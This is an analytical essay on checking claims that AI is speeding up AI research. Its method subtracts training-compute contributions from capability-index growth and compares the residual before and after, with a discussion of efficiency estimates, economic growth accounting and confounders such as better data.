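# Testing claimed AI research speedups against capability gains that training compute does not explain

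## What the test compares, and why anyone would run it

AI developers use their own models to help build the next ones, and some of them report that this makes their research faster. If the effect is large, it could compound, since better models would further speed up research. Outsiders cannot watch the research, but they can measure the resulting models. To test a claimed speedup, an analyst takes the growth in capability of a developer's models, subtracts the part that larger training runs explain, and checks whether the remainder, called the residual, has grown as fast as the claim implies.

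Most of the published claims describe activity inside the companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August 2026. Experiments per active experimenter were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics because the tasks that agents do worst become the bottleneck, and it notes that its supply of computing power grew over the same period. Anthropic reports in its essay *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

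Asking researchers does not settle the matter either. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how inaccurate such estimates can be. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes a METR trial from the previous year in which open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Later models are far better, but METR can no longer easily repeat the experiment because developers are reluctant to work without AI.

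A developer also has incentives to overstate or understate the figure. A large speedup appeals to investors, recruits and customers, and OpenAI repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a text about what businesses can do with its products. Safety policy and regulation create the opposite incentive. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which Anthropic judged in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 had not crossed, and a company that reports a dramatic speedup invites rules against it. One company can face both pressures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as the company published its acceleration figures. These incentives are not evidence that anyone has misreported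 anything, but they are a reason to want a check that does not rely on the developer's own account.

### Compute, efficiency and capability scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers use it in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With the same methods and data, more compute generally produces a more capable model.

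Methods and data do not stay fixed, however. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives rough estimates that it has improved several-fold a year. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, since better data may account for more of the improvement than better algorithms do. If AI speeds up research, the capability developers get from the same amount of compute should rise faster than before.

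To see that, one needs a measure of capability that stays useful for years, and models soon reach the top of any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale covering 179 models. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them together so that the predicted score, σ(α(C − D)), is close to the real one. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. Models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same benchmark. The research institute Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The zero point and the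 size of a unit are arbitrary, so only differences between models and rates of growth are meaningful.

Capability can rise without more training compute, so the two need to be measured separately. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, a gap about as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier. Yet Epoch AI explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, by using a smaller model and concentrating on the later phases of training.

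### Uplift and the progress multiplier

"Speedup" can mean two different quantities, and the test requires distinguishing between them. Uplift is how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves with AI than without it. The multiplier is normally smaller than uplift because research also requires computing power. An idea that took an afternoon to code may still take a lot of computing power to test.

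Kwa applies this chain to Anthropic's eightfold code figure. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has done nothing for the other half, then under a standard economic model eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Allowing for the share of progress that depends on compute reduces the speedup of research and development to about 1.8. The eightfold figure can therefore be accurate and still imply a progress multiplier below two. The multiplier could be lower still if AI writes wordier code, or code of little use.

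The word "uplift" is ambiguous. Anthropic surveyed technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, and obtained an average uplift of about four, but it estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, distinguishes three things the four could mean. The first and most demanding is that the AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings. The second is that it is worth as much as quadrupling the staff, which is a good deal less because people working side by side get in each other's way. The third is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still if many of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Greenblatt guessed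 that uplift in the first sense was about 1.55.

Greenblatt estimates that if staff really worked four times faster, algorithmic progress would run about 2.15 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only about 1.75 times as fast, because roughly a third of overall progress comes from larger training runs. An analyst who has subtracted the gains from training compute should therefore compare the residual with the 2.15 figure.

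### The four steps

The test itself is short:

1. Measure how fast capability rises across the developer's best successive models, in index points per year.
2. Estimate how many of those points came from extra training compute, and subtract them. This requires the compute slope, k, which is the number of points gained when training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.72) with methods and data held fixed.
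3. Do this for the period before the claimed speedup and again for the period after it, and divide the later rate of residual growth by the earlier one.
4. Convert the developer's claim into a progress multiplier, work out what change in the residual it predicts, and compare the two.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that tripling training compute adds 4 points (a k of about 3.6), and that a developer's models improved by 10 points a year before the claimed speedup and 15 points a year after it. The test's result then depends on how fast compute grew in the second period.

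| Points per year | Before (compute triples each year) | After, if compute still triples | After, if compute grows ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Part due to compute | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Residual | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Residual relative to before | | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Suppose the developer claims a progress multiplier of 2 and had negligible AI help before. All else equal, the residual should then have risen from 6 points a year to 12. The first outcome comes close to that. In the second, capability accelerated just as much, but most of the acceleration came from more training compute.

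The slope ratio is a simpler measure that divides the later rate of capability growth by the earlier one and ignores compute. In the table it is 1.5 in both outcomes. That overstates the change in research if compute growth has sped up. If compute growth has held steady, 1.5 understates the change, because compute's constant contribution dilutes it. The main advantage of the slope ratio is that it needs no compute data, which outsiders often lack. Ho and colleagues used it to look for sudden accelerations, and Anthropic adapted their method to track its own models. Anthropic found that its trend had bent upward by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that the slope "does not, on its own, tell us why".

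More compute is an obvious possible explanation in such cases. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending also covers serving customers and running experiments, so it does not measure training compute alone, but it is growing too fast to ignore.

### The residual in economics

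Economists have long done this kind of subtraction. In 1957 Robert Solow split the growth of American output into parts due to more capital, more labour, and a remainder. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of national income and labour 70%, then capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The remaining 1.1 points are the Solow residual, which economists commonly interpret as technological progress.

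In the AI version, capability stands in for output and training compute for the inputs. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Solow could take the weights of his inputs from the shares of income that went to capital and labour, but there are no comparable income data for AI capability, so an analyst has to estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Solow also subtracted the contribution of labour, whereas the AI test does not subtract that of researchers, so a developer that doubles its research staff may raise its residual without any help from AI.

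Before Solow's paper appeared, Moses Abramovitz had warned against reading too much into such a remainder. In *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (1956), he found that net output per head had roughly quadrupled in about 75 years, while the combined input of labour and capital per head had risen by only some 14%. Almost all of the growth was in the residual, and Abramovitz called its size "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. Part of the residual was mismeasurement, since the usual statistics did not count spending on education, health or research as investment, and part was probably economies of scale.

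Nearly four decades later, Abramovitz (1993) argued in *The Search for the Sources of Growth* that the problem was worse, because subtraction assumes that the sources of growth work independently and add up, and they do not. In the nineteenth century, new technology could enter production only through heavy investment in machinery and structures, so the accounts counted growth that depended on invention as capital's contribution. Compute and research may be hard to separate for a similar reason. Epoch AI describes improvements that save more compute in larger training runs, and the gains from these cannot be cleanly divided between the larger run and the better method.

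In July 2026, METR made the corresponding point about AI, that estimating how much of a rise in capability is due to AI's own research work also requires estimating what human research and training compute contributed. The residual test accounts for compute but leaves human research to be argued about separately, so a large jump in the residual could come from one good idea that a person had. The historical data may contain such a case. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate at the frontier nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and they attribute at least part of the increase to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

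METR also called measures of this kind "intrinsically a lagging metric", because a gain becomes visible only once a finished model contains it. At OpenAI, for example, agents' total running time overtook the hours of human work only in June 2026. Much of the design of a model released that September was presumably done in earlier months, so the first fair evidence on the summer's figures would come from later models.

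## How capability growth is split into a compute part and a residual

To subtract the contribution of training compute, an analyst has to know how much capability a given increase in compute buys. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship with a short equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability on their scale, k is the compute slope, F is training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term, b, covers everything else that affects capability, mainly the quality of methods and data. A developer with a higher b gets a more capable model from the same compute.

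Because of the logarithm, equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of capability. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten times as much extra compute. If a developer's compute grows by a factor G in a year, its capability therefore grows by

ΔC = k ln G + Δb

The first part, k ln G, is the contribution of compute. The second, Δb, is the residual.

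The equation also converts the residual into algorithmic efficiency. When b rises by Δb, a developer can match last year's capability with ln F lower by Δb/k, so the compute needed for that capability has fallen by a factor of exp(Δb/k). An error in k affects this figure twice. If the estimate of k is too low, the residual is too large, and each unit of it converts into too large a compute saving. Published rates of efficiency growth are therefore much less certain than the residual.

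All this assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged. That is a simplification, since some methods save more compute in larger training runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

### Estimating the compute slope

Fitting a line to capability against ln F across all models with known compute figures gives a slope that overestimates k. Newer models usually have better methods as well as more compute, so the slope includes the effect of both.

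As an extreme case of this error, suppose an analyst plots only frontier models, whose capability rises by 0.55 units each year while their compute grows fivefold each year. The slope of capability against log compute would be 0.55 / ln 5, or about 0.34. Compute would then seem to explain all of the growth, and the residual would be zero however much the methods had improved.

As a check, Ho and colleagues fitted one line to all models. This gave a k of 0.22 and implied that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of only 2.7 to 3.5 a year, but they warn that this method overstates k. Adding release date to the regression should help in principle, because the date can account for improvement in methods. But compute and release date are so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects. With release date included, the estimated improvement was 20× a year, which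 corresponds to a k of about 0.12, roughly half the value from the single line.

Their main estimate instead relies on model families that share a recipe. Since methods and data are the same throughout, b is constant within a family, and the slope of capability against ln F is k. They had enough data for three families, all made by Meta and each with four models:

| Family | k | Growth in b, units a year (95% interval) | Annual fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
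|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units to C. With k fixed at that average, b for each model is C − k ln F. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, developers needed about one-sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

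The analysis excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because a distilled model's own training compute understates what it took to produce it. Including them adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15, and changes the result only slightly, to about 5× a year. Using the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, gives a faster rate of about 9× a year. The rate for the most capable models is the closer match for a test of one developer's best successive models.

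The weak point is LLaMA 3.1, whose k is much lower than that of the other two families and alone produces the top of the range. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of it but found no good reason to exclude it. It is also the newest of the three, so its low k may describe current models better than the average does. In any case, an analyst who tests Anthropic or OpenAI has to use a k estimated from twelve Meta models, without knowing whether either company gets the same return on compute as Meta.

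Ho and colleagues also estimated the residual without k. They grouped models with similar training compute and found that capability within a group rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, somewhat above their main estimate of 0.3. They also grouped models with similar capability and found that the compute required fell by a median of about 10× a year. The medians are reassuring, but individual groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units and from 2× to 400×. Such comparisons can give badly wrong estimates when two models are released close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction to a full year gives an improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

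### An illustrative developer

A hypothetical developer's models improve by 0.55 units a year, the average pace of the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data, and its training compute grows fivefold a year. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown at that rate since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

Converting this to ECI points requires two models scored on both scales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. They score 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so 0.84 units equal 20 points, and one unit is about 23.8 points. The developer's 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13.1 points a year, and a k of 0.168 units is about 4 points.

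The conversion is approximate because the 150-point anchor is GPT-5 at its medium setting, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, whereas the score of 2.65 is for the high setting. It still works fairly well for older models. It puts Claude 3 Opus at 126.7 points and GPT-4o at 129.0, compared with Epoch AI's listed scores of 126.5 and 128.8. For the original GPT-4, it is about one point too low.

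Fivefold growth in compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year, or 6.4 points, which leaves a residual of 0.28 units, or 6.7 points. Dividing 0.28 by k and taking the exponential gives an efficiency improvement of 5.3× a year. Ho and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 6×, because they measured the growth of b directly in the models that have compute estimates. Here, the growth of b is what remains of the average growth after subtracting compute's contribution.

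The highest and lowest values of k from the three families give noticeably different splits:

| | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part due to compute, units a year (ECI points) | 0.19 (4.6) | 0.27 (6.4) | 0.32 (7.7) |
| Residual, units a year (ECI points) | 0.36 (8.5) | 0.28 (6.7) | 0.23 (5.4) |
| Residual as a share of growth | 65% | 51% | 41% |
| Annual fall in compute needed | 20× | 5.3× | 3.1× |

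From the first column to the last, the efficiency rate changes by a factor of more than six, but the residual changes by a factor of only 1.6. The residual in points is therefore a better basis for the test than a headline figure such as "20× a year".

More recent data give a similar result for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If compute still contributes 6.4 points a year, the residual is 7.6 points, equivalent to an efficiency improvement of about 6.6× a year.

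The same source gives only 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Fivefold compute growth should have supplied 6.4 points by itself, so the residual would be slightly negative. It is more likely that compute for these models grew more slowly than the industry trend, or that k is too high for them, than that methods got worse. Using an industry average in place of a developer's own compute figures is therefore risky.

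### How compute dilutes a change in the residual

Suppose AI help makes the illustrative developer's algorithmic efficiency improve twice as fast (a progress multiplier of 2), while compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The residual doubles from 0.28 to 0.56 units a year. Compute still adds 0.27 units, so total growth rises from 0.55 to 0.83 units a year, and the slope ratio is only about 1.5.

For the slope ratio to reach 2, total growth would have to be 1.10 units a year. Compute supplies 0.27 of that, so the residual would have to be 0.83, about three times its original size. In general, if the residual starts out as a share s of growth and then rises by a factor m, with compute growth unchanged,

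slope ratio = 1 + s(m − 1)

For this developer, the residual's share of growth, s, is 0.51. If k is 0.12, the share is larger, and doubling the residual gives a slope ratio of 1.65. If k is 0.20, doubling the residual gives a slope ratio of 1.4, and the residual would have to rise 3.4-fold to double the overall growth rate.

Doubling the residual squares the annual efficiency factor, so 5.3× a year becomes about 28×. At a slope ratio of 2, where the capability trend becomes twice as steep, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 140-fold every year. An analyst who expects a twofold research speedup to double the slope of the capability trend will wrongly conclude that the speedup did not happen.

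Subtracting the compute part corrects for the dilution, but the correction depends on k. If observed growth rises from 0.55 to 0.83 units a year, the residual has risen by a factor of 1.8 if k is 0.12, 2.0 if k is 0.168, and 2.2 if k is 0.20. This spread is tolerable, but it becomes much wider when the original residual is small, because the analyst is then dividing by a number close to zero.

Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the residual rose about fivefold with the average k, threefold with the lowest k and twelvefold with the highest. None of these figures is a reliable measure of how much research sped up. The slope ratio for the same data is 1.95 regardless of k, and it may be the safer statistic to report when baseline growth is this slow.

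### Other estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Other researchers have measured how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, with results from about 3× to 60× a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

The usual reference point is an older estimate from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8× a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which has contributed a lot to recent models. The paper also notes that compute and algorithms improved at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

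The model behind the 2024 estimate also assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date, a problem Epoch AI discusses in its more recent work. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Following a single developer over time avoids the assumption. The 2024 estimate is mainly of historical interest for testing claims made in 2026.

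Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used model families as Ho and colleagues did, but measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They estimated an improvement of about 3.5× a year from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. This broadly agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate, which is useful because the capability scales differ, but the two studies share one model family, the one with the unusual k.

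In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, against training compute, release period and developer for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the top models' performance, far more than the share of about half in the illustrative split. Methods shared across the industry still improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first release period and the last, or about 3.5× a year.

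One reason is that the compute of the top models in their data rose almost 5,000-fold, much faster than five times a year, so compute was bound to dominate. Another is that the top model in the last period was GPT-4.5, which was inefficient for an OpenAI model, according to their regression. If the data had extended to GPT-5, which was more capable and used less compute, compute's share would presumably have been lower.

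The regression is also poorly suited to detecting a speedup at one company. It gives each developer a fixed advantage for the whole period, so if one developer's methods began to improve faster than everyone else's, the gain would be counted among the unexplained differences between individual models. Those differences are large. Among major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

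The residual can also be estimated from prices, without data on training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a residual of about 3× a year.

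The price-based figure measures the efficiency of running a model, not of training one. A developer can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, in which case the lower price comes from extra training compute. The figure is better suited to other questions, such as how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support, which Tadepalli (2026) asks in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli gives the price-based estimate half the weight in an average of four estimates and arrives at 2.5× a year.

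The highest figures are for catching up with a capability that someone has already reached. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each of a series of capability levels. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year, and by about 60× in an average weighted toward the levels with better data. Overall, Scher expected a 20× decline over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

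One objection is that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive this result. Both are reputed to have made up for mediocre methods with a lot of compute, so any later model that matched them would look remarkably efficient. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The two models are therefore mostly not the cause, but an average that changes by a quarter when two models are removed is not robust. For one of the capability levels, the rate was about 30,000× a year, which Epoch AI calls ludicrously fast.

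Even a precise catch-up rate would be the wrong baseline for a frontier developer. A company that is catching up can train on the outputs of the model that first reached a given capability, and it knows that the capability is achievable. Newer models also reason more before they answer, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute when the model runs.

Epoch AI's most recent estimate of efficiency growth dates from February 2026, and its November update on trends gives a rate for compute but not for efficiency. In the February estimate, Anson Ho's best guess, including the later phases of training, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho stressed that the evidence was weak, particularly for the later phases, because developers publish little about the compute they use there. A simple comparison suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a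 year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

For the residual test, these disagreements matter less than they seem to. The test needs the residual's share of growth, and that depends on the logarithm of the efficiency rate. If efficiency improves by a factor E each year and compute grows fivefold, the share is ln E / (ln E + ln 5):

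| Estimate | Efficiency improvement per year | Residual's share of growth | Slope ratio if the residual doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.8× | 39% | 1.4 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 44% | 1.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 53% | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 59% | 1.6 |
| MIRI, catching up | 16× to 60× | 63% to 72% | 1.6 to 1.7 |

Tadepalli makes the same calculation for three of these sources, with slightly different inputs, and gets shares of 40%, 46% and 52%. Efficiency estimates that differ twentyfold therefore give residual shares that differ less than twofold. Under any of these estimates, a developer whose algorithmic efficiency starts improving twice as fast should see its capability trend steepen by roughly 40 to 70%, if its compute keeps growing at the same rate.

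## What the residual contains besides AI-assisted research

The residual grows whenever a developer gets more capability from the same training compute. Better data, new kinds of training, larger research teams and help from bigger models can all raise it, even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

The effect of these other causes on the test depends on whether they change between the two periods. Suppose the illustrative developer's residual is 6.7 points a year, of which 2 come from data bought from outside suppliers, and AI can speed up only the work behind the other 4.7. If AI doubles the pace of that work, the residual rises to 11.4 points, or 1.7 times its old value, and the test understates the speedup. If AI has no effect but the purchased data starts to contribute 6 points instead of 2, the residual rises to 10.7 points, or 1.6 times its old value, and an outsider could hardly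 distinguish this case from the first.

### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public dataset. They then trained small models on different pairings of recipe and dataset, using various amounts of compute up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens (word fragments) from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Recent datasets such as UltraFineWeb draw on far more of the web, and their makers train a classifier to pick out the text that improves models most.

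Patel and Han compared small models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Researchers usually compare small models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, but that would not work here because the models had learned from different kinds of text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and improvements in model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were largely independent, since the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

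The residual depends on the logarithms of the gains from data and models, which are 2.5 and 1.3, so data's share is about two-thirds. Together the gains come to about 44×, or 1.9× a year. That is much slower than the 6× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for frontier models, partly because the experiment covers only public pretraining methods.

The split may also differ at the frontier, where training runs use millions of times more compute. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less there. A large model can absorb bad text that would waste a small model's limited capacity, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a supporting comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the dataset built by the team that ran the comparison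 did better. Small experiments probably also understate the value of model design, since many design changes help keep very large training runs from failing, which is rarely a problem for small ones.

The residual also includes gains from the data that developers now buy. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) puts the annual revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A sharp rise in this spending would raise the residual just as a research speedup would.

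Subtracting all progress in data would still be a mistake. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements to datasets are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error: change the data, train a model and check whether it scores better. Data work may therefore be one of the first areas to show a real speedup.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

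Some methods raise the compute slope, k, instead of b, so their advantage over older methods grows with the size of the training run. A developer that adopts such a method gains more from each increase in compute than the old k predicts, and the residual includes the excess.

Let k be the slope that an analyst measured on older models, and k′ the slope of the method that the developer now uses. In a year in which compute grows by a factor G and nobody at the company has a new idea, capability grows by k′ ln G. The analyst subtracts k ln G, which leaves

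apparent residual = (k′ − k) ln G

The apparent residual is positive if k′ is larger than k, and it rises when compute grows faster.

The best-studied case is the replacement of the LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, by the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes and measured pretraining loss. After subtracting 1.9 units of loss, which they attribute to the unpredictability of text itself, they found that the remaining loss fell in proportion to F^−0.093 for the Transformer and F^−0.067 for the LSTM, where F is training compute. The ratio of the exponents is about 1.39, so multiplying compute by 10 reduces a Transformer's remaining loss by the same factor as multiplying it by about 24 does for an LSTM.

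In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at a high loss to 29× at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77× at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, they estimate that all the improvements they considered combine to 3,360×. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale: the switch to an early form of the Transformer (352×) and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data (3.7×).

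Suppose, for example, that the analyst's k of 0.168 comes from older models, and the developer has since adopted a method that steepens the slope as much as the Transformer did, making its true slope 0.233. If compute grows fivefold a year, the apparent residual is 0.10 units, or 2.5 ECI points, even with no new ideas. If compute growth then rises to tenfold a year, the apparent residual rises to 3.6 points. The analyst would mistake the faster growth in compute for faster research.

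Measuring k on models that use the current method removes the problem. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters with a hypothetical series of ever larger models that all use the same method. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when they are compared with ordinary Transformers. The k of 0.168 comes from three Llama families, all of them Transformers, so the 2017 switch to Transformers does not distort the test.

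Some newer methods might yield larger efficiency gains at larger scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives mixture-of-experts as its main example, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP, and within each study the gain grows with compute. The Llama families do not use this design. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better at scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce the successes, but it found no conclusive evidence. If either effect is large, 0.168 is too low for current models, and part of their residual is due to compute.

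The size of the effect is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total moved from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. Scale dependence also cannot be the whole explanation. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data seems a more natural explanation for that.

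### How many new ideas there have been

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. Byrnes argues that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. The faster rates in the literature would then come mostly from scale, data and double-counting. In Byrnes's example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. A developer that switched to the Transformer in 2018 and changed nothing but scale afterwards would appear to have become ten times as efficient by 2025.

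As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 2.5× from code tuned to the hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total. The factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40×, close to the 44× that Patel and Han later measured, and the division between data and models is similar. Both comparisons start from GPT-2 and involve small models, so their agreement is only weak evidence about frontier models.

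The main reply is that the experiments left out most recent methods. A commenter on Byrnes's post counted six innovations in the tests by Gundlach and colleagues and more than 40 in the field. The technical reports for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 alone describe more than a dozen others, including training a model to predict several tokens at once and a version of the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2×. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised the estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5× to 10×. One of the paper's authors answered that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that these methods fall outside that period.

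That answer is fair, but it limits what the paper can contribute to the test. The claimed AI speedups are for 2025 and 2026, and no comparable experiment covers methods from those years. Slow invention before 2023 would not show that invention was still slow when AI began to help.

The commenter also noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Both explanations are plausible, and the difference would appear in the residual either way.

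The residual excludes some engineering gains. Code that keeps chips busier lets a developer run more operations on the same hardware, which an analyst records as more training compute. If AI helped write that code, the test subtracts AI's contribution. This has probably not mattered much so far, because the share of the chips' theoretical speed that developers achieved varied by less than a factor of two between 2019 and 2025 in the large training runs that the commenter lists.

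### New kinds of training and the 2024 trend break

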